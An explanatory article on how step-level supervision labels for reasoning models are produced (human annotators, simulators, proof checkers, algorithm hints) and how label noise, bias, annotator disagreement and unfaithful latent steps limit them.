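# Supervision labels for intermediate reasoning steps: where they come from and how they fail

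## What a step label is and what it is used for

In machine learning, a step label is training information about one intermediate step between a question and its answer. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, solve many arithmetic, logic and programming problems more reliably when they work through such steps than when they answer immediately. The people who train them can therefore supply labels for the steps as well as the answer.

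Suppose an author has to write 3 books of 400 pages each and writes 20 pages a day. How many days does the work take? One solution has two steps, 3 × 400 = 1200 and 1200 / 20 = 60. If a model outputs these lines as text before it gives the answer, they are written steps, and the sequence is called a trace, or chain of thought. A model can also represent the 1200 internally, as a vector of activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer inside the network), and output only "60". The 1200 is then a hidden step, which much of the literature calls a latent step.

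A line of code can check the 60, but most tasks have no such check for their steps, so the labels have to come from human annotators, solvers and simulators, calculations that start with final answers, or other models. Each source introduces its own errors, and a model trained on the labels learns from those too.

### Three jobs

The most familiar use of a step label is to record whether a step is correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had people label each step of model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and released 800,000 of the labels as a dataset called PRM800K. Positive meant correct and reasonable, negative meant incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral covered doubtful cases, such as a step that is valid but misleading. On the book problem, 3 × 400 = 1200 would be labeled positive and 1200 / 20 = 50 negative.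 Labels of this kind are used to train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict after each step whether the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the predicted probabilities to score a whole solution, so two steps rated 0.98 and 0.90 give a score of about 0.88. They sampled many solutions to a problem and kept the one with the highest score.

A label can also supply the content of the step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a DeepMind model on the human-written traces in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The label for the first step of the book problem is then the string "3 × 400 = 1200", and training raises the probability that the model assigns to exactly those characters after the question. This is stricter than a verdict in one respect, because correct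 steps that differ from the label count as errors. For example, a solver could also begin with 400 / 20 = 20 days per book and continue with 3 × 20 = 60. A competent annotator would mark both steps correct, but neither matches the content label.

Third, a step label can serve as a training target for a hidden state. Hidden states have no observable ground truth (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*), so nobody can write down the correct activations for "1200 pages in all". Researchers use the written step instead. They train the state so that a decoder can produce "3 × 400 = 1200" from it, or so that it lies close to a vector computed from that text.

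### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision trains a model on the final answer alone. Process supervision trains it on labels for the steps, which help locate mistakes. If a model writes 3 × 400 = 1200 and then 1200 / 20 = 50, checking the final answer shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while step labels place it in the division. Lightman and colleagues point out that the two kinds of supervision carry the same information for a fully correct solution.

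Outcome supervision also rewards right answers that come from bad reasoning. A model might multiply 3 books by 20 pages a day and get 60, which is meaningless but matches the answer key. Process supervision rewards reasoning that a person has endorsed, and it favors steps that people can follow, which makes the model's work easier to inspect. Uesato and colleagues give the example of teaching, where wrong reasoning behind a right answer can harm a student and is hard to filter out.

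Their experiments mostly support this. The two approaches had similar error rates on final answers, at 23.5% for a model trained on answer correctness and 22.3% for one trained to imitate human traces. Their reasoning steps differed much more. Among problems with a correct final answer, 12.4% of solutions from the best model trained only on final answers contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on traces and then on step verdicts. However, reinforcement learning against a reward model lowered this figure to 5.5%, even though that reward model had learned from final answers.

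Step labels also improved the answers when Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger base model and far more human feedback. On recent examinations in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, their process reward model picked a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had very different training data, so the type of label may not account for the whole gap between them. In a smaller experiment that held the data fixed, the process reward model again did better than the outcome one, though its step labels came from the large reward model rather than from people.

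### The training loss

A loss is a number that training drives down by adjusting the model's weights. When one model learns from both answers and steps, the loss has the general form

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{step}}$$

The answer term is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer. If the model gives 60 a probability of 0.5, the term is about 0.69, and at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The step term measures the mismatch between the model's steps and their labels, and its form depends on what the labels are used for. For content labels, it is the same negative logarithm, summed over the text of the steps. A process reward model is usually a separate network with its own loss, and its outputs are used later to choose among the solver's solutions or as a reward for the solver.

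For hidden steps, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, write the two terms out in a way that shows what each depends on. In slightly simplified notation:

$$L_{\text{answer}} = -\log p(a \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_K) \qquad L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(s_k \mid z_k)$$

Here *x* is the question, *a* the answer, *z*ₖ the *k*-th hidden step and *s*ₖ the written step that serves as its label. Wei and colleagues train a decoder to produce "3 × 400 = 1200" from *z*₁ alone. Training backpropagates the decoder's errors through *z*₁ into the model. They discard the decoder after training.

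The weight λ sets how much a mismatch in the steps counts relative to a wrong answer. At zero, training uses only outcome supervision. At a very high value, training favors better-matching steps even if the answers get worse. Chen and colleagues set λ to 1, as does the basic method in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026). *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) settles on 5. These values are not comparable across papers because a squared distance between vectors and a log-probability of text are in different units.

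### Three faults

The loss is computed the same way whether or not a label is true, so a false label affects the weights as much as a true one. The damage depends on how the false labels are distributed.

Label noise is random error in the labels. Two careful annotators could easily disagree about the line "3 × 20 = 60" if it had no words around it, because it is right if the 20 means days per book and wrong if it means pages per day. Uesato and colleagues had 20% of their training solutions labeled twice. They discarded about a fifth of their data by removing the work of annotators who often disagreed with others and problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous, but some disagreement remained. One of their best systems had a rate of faulty working of 3.5% on average across raters, but 0.5% if both raters had to see the error and 6.5% if one was enough. Some of that spread may come from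 raters who are consistently stricter, which is not noise because it is not random. More labels will average out the errors that are random.

Label bias is error that leans in one direction, and adding more labels reinforces it. Suppose a program grades the reasoning in whole solutions by checking only the final answer. Every solution that makes the mistake of multiplying books by pages per day passes, while hardly any sound solution fails, so nearly all the grading errors are false passes. Lightman and colleagues report this weakness in their own outcome labels. When they graded solutions with their large reward model instead of the answer check, the reward models trained on those grades improved noticeably. They attribute the gain to better treatment of solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

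A label can also be accurate but misleading when read as a judgment of a single step. One of the reward models in Uesato and colleagues' study outputs "correct" or "incorrect" after every step, but its training labels record whether the whole solution reached the right answer. In the trace that ends with 1200 / 20 = 50, the first line, 3 × 400 = 1200, is therefore labeled "incorrect" even though the multiplication is right. The study's human labels have a milder version of the same problem. They record whether the steps *so far* are correct, so a correct division after an early mistake is also labeled "incorrect".

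The reward model's predictions agreed more closely with human verdicts on the steps than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their dataset.

### Matched, decodable and used

A low step loss shows only that the model's steps match the labels, even if the labels are flawless. For hidden steps, it does not guarantee either of two further properties.

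A step is decodable if a trained reader, such as a probe or a decoder, can recover its content from the model's internal state. Matching the label is nearly the same as being decodable when the step loss rewards a decoder for printing the step, but when the loss rewards closeness to a target vector, a state can match the target well and be hard to decode. Chen and colleagues argue that a state can have a small average error and still point in the wrong direction. A probe they trained afterwards recovered the written steps less well from states trained for closeness than from states trained for reconstruction.

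A step is used if altering it changes the answer in the way its content predicts. If we replace the hidden 1200 with the hidden 1600 that the model computes for four books, but leave the question at three, the answer should change from 60 to 80. Such a replacement inside a running model is called an intervention. If the answer stays at 60, the model has a bypass, a route to the answer that does not pass through the step. The equations above allow a bypass because the answer term depends on the question *x* as well as on the hidden steps. The decoder can read 1200 from *z*₁ even when the model computes the answer directly from *x*. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) found models that kept their accuracy on a logic task when the hidden steps were removed or corrupted.

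If the answer jumps to 37, the step affects the answer somehow, but not through its content. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that intervening on a single hidden step can change the answer, with uneven effects across steps. This shows that a step can influence the answer, but leaves open whether it does so through its content.

Ouali and colleagues tested separately whether a step's values can be decoded and whether the model uses them. They changed one number in a question to make a twin with a different answer, inserted the model's steps for the twin into its run on the original question, and checked whether the model gave the twin's answer. With written steps, it did in 97% of 824 pairs. With Coconut, an early method that feeds a model's last hidden state back in as its next input, it did in 7%. Part of that gap arises because Coconut often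 gets the twin wrong, but even on pairs where it could solve both versions, the figure was only 19%. On pairs where the changed number altered an intermediate value, the twin's values could be decoded from Coconut's hidden steps 45% of the time, but the answer followed the twin in only 9%. With CODI, another hidden-step method, the answer followed the twin in 40% of these pairs, while the twin's values could be decoded in 25%, so a step can also affect the answer when a particular decoding method fails to recover its value.

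Zhao and colleagues give one example in which the decoded steps are correct but the model's answer is wrong. A ship sails out at 10 miles an hour from 1 to 4 o'clock and returns at 6 miles an hour, and the model had to work out how long the return trip takes. The steps decoded from its hidden states were 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 / 6 = 5, but it answered 2. They take this as evidence that the model did not use the decoded steps to reach its answer. They are probably right, though a model that used the steps and then made an error at the end would produce the same result, and only an intervention could distinguish the two cases.

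Chen and colleagues added a step-decoding loss to a small model whose hidden steps were otherwise trained only on the final answer. It reached 18.2% accuracy, against 18.7% for a model with no steps. Their explanation is that the hidden states held enough information to decode the steps, but the model did not use those states to produce its answer. However, their probe recovered the steps poorly from the same states, so the model may not have matched its labels well in the first place.

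Hidden steps can pass both tests. In the three-step polynomial problems of *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), the first intermediate value became readable early in the hidden sequence and the second at its end. Copying early hidden states from a correct run into a run with a corrupted input restored much of the lost accuracy. In some runs, though, the last value became readable with no clear sign of the one before it.

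## Labels from human annotators

Annotators usually label one solution at a time. They see a problem and a model's solution, split into steps, and read until they find a wrong step. In most projects, they report only the position of that step, or that there is no error, and the researchers convert this report into a label for each step.

Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the reference solution from GSM8K and asked them to find the first step with a "major mistake", defined as a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake received the label "correct", and the mistaken step and all later ones received "incorrect". After cleaning, the training set held 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Each judgment therefore set about six labels on average, so errors come in runs. For example, an annotator who places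 the mistake two steps too late mislabels two consecutive steps.

At first the annotators also had to write a corrected version of the mistaken step. The researchers dropped this requirement because some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution when the model had taken a different valid route, and because agreement between annotators was hard to measure.

### After the first error

Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, a correct division counts as incorrect if it follows a wrong multiplication. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also labels any step based on an earlier mistake incorrect, because a solution must be entirely right to get full marks in a mathematics competition. A teacher who gives credit for work carried forward from an error would mark the division correct.

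Many projects label nothing after the first error. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this in *ProcessBench* because they consider the correctness of later steps debatable. Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first mistake because further labels would have given process supervision an even larger information advantage in their comparison with outcome supervision. Further labels would also have cost more, since an annotator who checks a solution without relying on its answer only has to find the first mistake.

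A reward model trained this way gets no labels for steps that follow an error, though it has to score such steps later. Multiplying the step scores limits the effect of this gap, because one low score at the first error is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

### How far two raters agree

Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate annotators on four solutions in which three of the researchers had independently identified the same first mistake. The 21 candidates who got at least three right became annotators. The researchers later removed four annotators who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time, along with their labels, which made up 21% of the data. When the researchers checked the disputed solutions by hand, they found that these four had typically made errors, so the cleaning probably removed more bad labels than good ones.

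The remaining annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.915. This slightly overstates their agreement, because the researchers computed it on the same problems they had used to exclude other annotators.

The training problems were also ones that the model's majority vote had got wrong, and a solution with a wrong answer often has a clear-cut mistake. To measure faulty reasoning, the researchers used solutions with *correct* answers, and kappa for whether the whole solution was sound fell to 0.34. Raw agreement was still 87%, but most of these solutions were sound, so two raters would often have agreed by chance (about 80% of the time, given the kappa).

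The error rates for reasoning depend on these less reliable judgments. The table shows the rates for five systems, in percent, when both raters had to find an error, when the two raters' rates are averaged, and when one rater was enough. Each system produced 200 solutions. For the system in the fourth row, both raters rejected one solution and only one rater rejected another twelve, so its rate ranges from 0.5 to 6.5.

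| Solver | Reward model that picks the solution | Both raters | Average | Either rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers | Outcome | 2.1 | 12.4 | 22.8 |
| Trained against an outcome reward model | Outcome | 2.6 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| Trained on human traces | Outcome | 0.6 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Trained on human traces | Process | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Human traces, then a process reward model | Process | 0.5 | 3.8 | 7.1 |

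The bottom three rows differ by at most 0.9 points on average, while the choice of rule changes each by six points or more, so this evidence doesn't support ranking those systems. The solver trained on final answers does worse than all three under every rule, which makes that comparison safer, although the "both raters" column depends on a handful of solutions.

The improvement from 12.4% to 5.5% is more fragile. Uesato and colleagues take it as evidence that a reward model trained on outcomes can do much of what process supervision does. But if an error counts only when both raters mark it, the rate rises slightly, from 2.1% to 2.6%, so the improvement comes entirely from a drop in errors that only one rater marked.

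Some of those errors are doubtful. The researchers printed five randomly chosen solutions that had a correct answer and a flagged step. In one, the annotator objected to a blank line before the answer, but the researchers would have accepted the solution. In another, the flagged step contained $0.10 written with a stray digit many decimal places along, but the total was still right.

### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

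Lightman and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, annotators judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow, and solutions often stalled in reasonable remarks that made no progress. In the second phase, annotators labeled whole solutions, stopping at the first negative step. The full release has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, or about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions after excluding quality-control items and steps that annotators could not complete.

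The paper defines the middle label, neutral, in two ways. The main text includes misleading steps, while the appendix applies the label to steps that are correct and easy to verify but make no progress. Under the appendix's definition, a misleading step would presumably be negative. How neutral steps were counted made little difference to choosing solutions. The reward model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time when neutral counted as positive and 77.4% when it counted as negative. But because a correct step can be labeled neutral for making no progress, a "positive" label reflects both correctness and usefulness.

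The way annotators were screened could also bias the labels. To join the second phase, annotators had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. Further test questions, mixed into the work, caught people whose quality slipped. These tests keep out careless annotators, but they also favor people who share the researchers' habits. If the researchers tend to let a certain kind of gap pass, annotators who object to it will score lower, and those who remain will agree with one another but miss the gap.

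Lightman and colleagues showed annotators the correct final answer but no reference solution. They withheld the reference solution to avoid favoring one path, and found that seeing the answer sometimes helped annotators clear up their own misunderstandings. Knowing the answer also shapes what annotators expect. If a solution reaches a different answer, they know it contains a mistake and may keep looking until something seems wrong. If the answer matches, they may read less closely.

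None of these studies hid the answer from some human annotators to measure how seeing it affects their labels. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on language models that were checking physics solutions. They gave seven models 82 solutions with wrong answers and presented each wrong answer as the known correct one. The models flagged an error 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. When the models checked 50 sound solutions against a false answer key, they flagged errors 58 points more often, and 83% of the new flags blamed a step in the middle of the solution. People may be less swayed by a supplied answer than models are, but Yeadon and colleagues warn that their own labels, made with the answer in view, may miss subtle errors in solutions that end correctly.

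The last choice is which solutions to label. Lightman and colleagues picked "convincing" wrong ones, which their current reward model rated highly but which missed the correct answer. Each of these should contain at least one step that the reward model scores incorrectly, so labeling it is more informative than labeling an obvious failure. In a simulation that used a large reward model in place of the annotators, a similar selection method made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

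Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly, although 73.1% of the individual steps are correct. This leaves relatively few solutions that could show a faulty step leading to a right answer, an error that outcome supervision cannot catch. Annotators who see mostly failed solutions may also come to expect a mistake in every one. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a related problem with university-level proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. They sent experts the proofs on which an automatic checker was least certain, and most of the experts' labels were negative. They caution that training a checker on these labels alone can bias it toward rejecting good proofs. They added about 1,200 positive examples by having models repair faulty proofs based on the experts' suggestions.

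Selecting solutions that look convincing but fail the answer check also picks up problems whose answer key is wrong, because a sound solution to such a problem will look convincing and fail the check. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grading occasionally misjudges solutions. The risk depends on the source of the problems. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers wrong or unphysical. Zheng and colleagues used older mathematics collections and found that annotators accepted a solution whose answer had been marked wrong in under 1% of cases, mostly on olympiad problems.

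### Harder problems

People can agree almost completely on step labels if the task is simple enough. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, asked annotators without special expertise to find the first mistake in tasks such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as they change places. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is complete agreement, was between 0.979 and 0.998. The researchers had chosen tasks in which mistakes were likely to be unambiguous.

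Zheng and colleagues' 3,400 solutions cover problems from grade-school word problems to olympiad questions. The researchers hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, but even they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth joined, and then a fifth if needed, until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all because no three of the five annotators agreed.

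Even among the solutions they kept, agreement fell as problems got harder. For faulty solutions to GSM8K problems, the first three annotators all chose the same step 66.7% of the time. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four collections, they did so 47.8% of the time. They agreed more often on sound solutions, 95.9% of the time for GSM8K and 80.1% for Omni-MATH.

According to the same labels, a faulty step appeared in 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH (the competition problems behind PRM800K), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. On the hardest problems, therefore, about half the solutions accepted by a program that checked only the final answer would have contained faulty reasoning.

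The trend is convincing, but the exact shares are less so. Annotators disagreed more about faulty solutions, so the discarded 30% probably contained many of them, and the true shares may be higher. But Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. Harder problems need more justification, so part of the rise may come from incomplete arguments.

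Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the first-error rule to science and logic in *LSR-Ben*. They discarded only about 15% of the solutions, and all three annotators agreed on 72% to 92% of the rest, depending on the field. However, their annotators read one another's reasons over two rounds and could change their minds, whereas Zheng and colleagues brought in more people. Discussion corrects oversights, but it also lets a confident annotator persuade the others.

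### Mistakes and unclear definitions

In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators labeled the same solutions to hard physics questions. Agreement between pairs was 0.859 on whether a solution contained an error, but only 0.434 on the exact step where the error occurred, or 0.643 if labels one step apart counted as agreement.

The pilot covered only 18 solutions to six questions, so another sample could easily give different values. A larger comparison supports the same conclusion, although only one of its two sets of labels came from humans. Physicists labeled 174 solutions in the main study, and two language models produced the second set by debating each other. The two sets agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

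Some disagreements of this kind are mistakes that a careful second reader would correct, such as when an annotator misreads a problem or objects to a blank line. Uesato and colleagues removed the work of four annotators whose disagreements were mostly mistakes of this sort.

Annotators can also disagree after reading carefully, because "the wrong step" has several sensible meanings. In an example that Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators, step 2 of a solution has a body falling from height 2*R* instead of the *R* given in the problem, and the solution uses 2*R* from then on. Step 7 contains an unrelated mistake that determines the numerical answer. Their rule is to mark the first false statement, which is in step 2. An annotator who looked for the step that made the answer wrong would choose step 7 without having misunderstood any physics.

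Models often try an approach, find that it fails and move on, and annotators in the pilot disagreed most about whether this exploration was an error. The final rule allows exploration but counts any false claim made along the way as an error. The rule is clear enough to follow, but the study cannot show whether it improved agreement among people, because the main round's 204 annotations covered 198 different solutions and almost none had two human annotators.

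Annotators following the rule also mark many harmless errors. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained a false step. Eight of these errors were in abandoned explorations or were repaired later, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that did not affect the requested result. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. Most of these labels are also less certain than the rest, since the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24. Zheng and colleagues did not classify errors by their consequences, so the 51.8% on Omni-MATH may also include many that have little effect.

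Labels also depend on how a solution is divided into steps. Some models write many short fragments and others write long paragraphs, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw the step boundaries before annotation. If a mistake begins at the end of one step and takes effect in the next, two annotators can see the same mistake and report different step numbers.

In the unclear cases, adding raters only shows which reading is most popular. A precise rule makes the labels consistent, but other teams may choose different rules. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim without proof as an error, whereas Pandit and colleagues give it no credit. In a reward model's training data, contradictions between these two kinds of label would look like noise, even if every annotator had followed the instructions.

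### Expert labels for hard proofs

In recent work on proofs, Kong and colleagues try to make the labels more informative. They reject the first-error rule because long proofs often contain a trivial slip before the flaw that matters. Experts with PhD-level training instead read the whole proof and classify errors as fatal if they invalidate the argument, or recoverable if they need only a small repair.

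One of their examples is a proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is a recoverable error. The fatal error is in step 9, which concludes that the circle must be the minimum because it is the only candidate, without proving that a minimum exists. A first-error label would mark step 5. If researchers then treated all later steps as incorrect, that would include steps 6 to 8, in which the expert found nothing wrong.

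Kong and colleagues drop this distinction in their overall verdicts. Under their scoring instructions, a proof counts as correct only if it has neither kind of error, so a proof with a single sign slip counts as incorrect.

Other projects have experts grade the whole proof. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts independently scored 48 solutions from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme, then agreed on a single grade where they differed. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a team of five experts graded more than 40% of their proofs twice and discussed any gap of more than one point. The paper attributes small differences over partly correct proofs to ambiguity in the proofs and to judgment that remains subjective even with a marking scheme. Experts who grade the whole proof don't have to agree on which step is wrong, but their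 grades can't train a model to locate the error.

Labeling the steps of proofs also takes a lot of time. Pandit and colleagues took 80 recent olympiad-level problems and had annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. Three rounds of review followed the first annotation. The work took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. At that rate, the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K would take nearly 190,000 hours.

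## Labels from simulators, solvers and reference algorithms

A program that generates a problem can also label its steps, because it computes the intermediate values on the way to the answer and only has to save them. For example, a script that writes word problems about authors and pages can store the step 3 × 400 = 1200 alongside the final answer, 60. The labels are correct unless the script has a bug, and generating more takes only computing time.

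Researchers at Stanford University and Facebook used this method for images in CLEVR, a dataset from 2016. Their software places a few cubes, spheres and cylinders in a virtual scene, renders a picture and records each object's shape, size, color, material and position. It also writes questions about the picture, each with a small program that finds the answer. For "How many red cubes are there?", the program selects the red objects, keeps the cubes among them and counts what remains. Running the program on the recorded data gives the result of every step, including the answer. Researchers have since trained models to output the program as well as the answer, and have generated labels the same way for maze searches, arithmetic and rotation puzzles.

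A model could also pick out the cubes first and then the red ones and get the same count, but the stored program has only one order. This hardly matters with three operations, but it matters more for algorithms that take dozens of steps.

### Proof checkers and logic solvers

Formal tools can label a language model's reasoning steps if the model writes them in a formal language. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present one such method, FoVer, in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. It uses Z3, a logic solver, and Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

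In one example, the premises are "if A then B", "if B then C" and A, and the goal is to derive C. A model first derives B from A and "if A then B". The solver Z3 searches for a case in which both premises hold and B is false. There is none, so the step is correct. The model then derives C from B and "if A then B". Z3 finds a case in which both of these hold and C is false, so the step is incorrect. C does follow from the original three premises, so a check of the conclusion alone would have missed the error.

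Isabelle normally stops at the first error. To label every step, Kamoi and colleagues run it once per step and mark all the other steps with the keyword "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept them without proof. A valid step after a mistake therefore counts as correct. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) takes its labels from the Lean 4 compiler but follows Uesato and colleagues' first-error rule. Even when the tool is exact, what a label means depends on the rule the researchers choose.

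The FoVer dataset contains 40,000 labeled steps, half correct and half incorrect, from proofs by two small language models. Kamoi and colleagues used it to train two process reward models, which they tested on ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' collection of human labels for ordinary written mathematics. The chance that a correct step scored higher than an incorrect one rose from 67% to 77% for one model and from 76% to 86% for the other, so training on formal steps also helped the models judge informal ones. The gains were smaller when the reward models chose the best of seven solutions, with average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rising from 53.0% to 54.7% for the first model and from 64.8% to 66.2% for the second.

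Training on formal labels can also make a reward model too strict. In one solution, a step rounded 245/45 to 5.44, which was harmless because the problem asked for an integer. The training lowered the model's score for this step from 1.00 to 0.68.

Formal labels also depend on the formal statement of the problem. A small language model translated FoVer's word problems into Isabelle and made mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, Jorge was 16 in 2005 and Simon is 24 years older, so Simon was 45 in 2010. The translation adds a stray 2005 to the formula for Simon's age, which makes him more than 2,000 years old. A proof step that repeats this formula has the label "correct" because it follows from the premises as translated.

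### Hints in the CLRS benchmark

Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning train networks to carry out classical algorithms, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a graph. The step labels, called hints, are the algorithm's own intermediate states. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) provides hints for 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*.

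Each example has inputs, hints and outputs. For sorting, the inputs are the numbers and their original positions, the output is the sorted order, and the hints record how the order changes as the algorithm runs. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) converts the examples to text for language models.

Most CLRS models are graph neural networks. They represent each number in a list as a node with its own vector, and the nodes update their vectors by exchanging messages. At each step, an encoder turns the inputs and the current hints into vectors, a processor passes messages between the nodes, and a decoder reads the next hints from the result. The model then feeds these hints into the following step. In simplified notation:

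$$z^{(t)} = \text{enc}(x, \hat{y}^{(t-1)}) \qquad h^{(t)} = P(z^{(t)}, h^{(t-1)}) \qquad \hat{y}^{(t)} = \text{dec}(h^{(t)})$$

Here *x* is the input, *ŷ* the predicted hints, *P* the processor and *h* the nodes' hidden vectors. After the last step, *T*, a separate decoder computes the answer from *h*⁽ᵀ⁾. The step term of the loss is the sum of the hint errors over all steps.

Because the answer decoder reads the hidden vectors rather than the predicted hints, it can decode the right answer from the vectors even when the hints are wrong.

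Early in training, the predicted hints are mostly wrong, and feeding them back would disrupt the next step. Veličković and colleagues therefore use teacher forcing, which replaces the model's predictions with the true hints. They apply it with probability 0.5 at each step. At test time the model has only its own predictions, so one wrong hint can cause errors in later steps. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) reports that Ibarz and colleagues later dropped teacher forcing.

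Veličković and colleagues trained their models on inputs with 16 nodes and tested them on inputs with 64. A network that has learned the algorithm should also work on the larger inputs. Their message-passing network scored over 90% on nearly all algorithms at 16 nodes, but at 64 nodes it averaged 45% and scored only 12% on sorting.

### Insertion sort on four numbers

Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and moves each into its place among those before it. CLRS records three hints for it. The iterator marks the item that moves at this step, and the slot marks the item whose place it takes. Each item also has a pointer to its predecessor in the current order, and the first item points to itself. For the list 5, 2, 4, 3, the hints are:

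| Step | Iterator | Slot | Current order | Predecessor pointers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5, 2, 4, 3 | 5→5, 2→5, 4→2, 3→4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2, 5, 4, 3 | 2→2, 5→2, 4→5, 3→4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2, 4, 5, 3 | 2→2, 4→2, 5→4, 3→5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2→2, 3→2, 4→3, 5→4 |

The pointers in the last row are also the output. At step 3, the textbook algorithm compares the 3 with 5, then with 4, then with 2. The hints leave out these comparisons because a graph neural network can examine all the positions at once.

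For each pointer, the network gives every node a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the labeled node's probability. At step 1, the label for the 5 is the 2. A network that already points the 5 to the 4, its predecessor in the final order, has a high loss. If the network sorted the whole list at step 1, three of its four pointers would count as wrong.

### One trajectory among many

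A network could in principle sort a list in a single round of messages, with each node looking at all the others and pointing to the largest number below its own. All sorting algorithms give the same output, but the hint loss favors only the one that produced the hints.

*Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* (Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković, 2023) argues that sequential algorithms are a poor fit for graph neural networks. A sequential algorithm performs one operation at a time, while a graph neural network updates all *n* nodes at every step, so at most about one of those updates is useful. The network must also learn to keep the other nodes' values unchanged and ignore the messages they receive.

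To test the idea, they trained networks on hints from a sequential and a parallel algorithm for the same task. For sorting, the sequential algorithm was bubble sort, which compares one pair of neighbors at a time. The parallel algorithm compares many separate pairs at once. Given 5, 2, 4, 3, it swaps the first and last pairs together to get 2, 5, 3, 4, then the middle pair to get 2, 3, 5, 4, and then the last pair to get 2, 3, 4, 5. This takes three rounds, while bubble sort makes six comparisons.

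The parallel hints gave better average scores on 64-node inputs for all three tasks and all four types of network. With a message-passing network, the score rose from 80% to 100% for searching a sorted list and from 34% to 75% for finding strongly connected components (groups of nodes that can all reach one another). For sorting it rose from 35% to 52%, but this gain is uncertain because results varied widely across the three training runs. The parallel algorithms also run for fewer steps, so the improvement may come partly from the shorter runs rather than the parallel work. The results still show that two sets of exact labels for the same task can have very different effects.

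Even for a single algorithm, someone has to decide which variables to record, and two accurate records can train different computations. Depth-first search follows one path through a graph as far as it can and then backtracks. The CLRS hints for it include the predecessor of every node, so the network can use them to find where to backtrack. *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković, 2023) instead records only the predecessor of the current node, so its network has to store earlier states on a stack and recall them, as a recursive program does.

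### Training without hints

Veličković and colleagues considered hints fundamental to progress on algorithmic reasoning. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) tested this by training three kinds of network on all 30 algorithms, with and without hints. Hints lowered each network's average score on test inputs from outside the training distribution, from 60.0% to 51.0%, from 57.0% to 52.3% and from 49.5% to 44.7%. Of the 90 combinations of network and algorithm, 58 scored lower with hints.

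The comparison with the nine-point gap best isolates the effect of the supervision, because its network always connects every node to every other. The second network takes some of its connections from the hints, so removing the hints changes those connections as well as the supervision. Hints helped in about a third of the comparisons, so the result doesn't show that they are always harmful.

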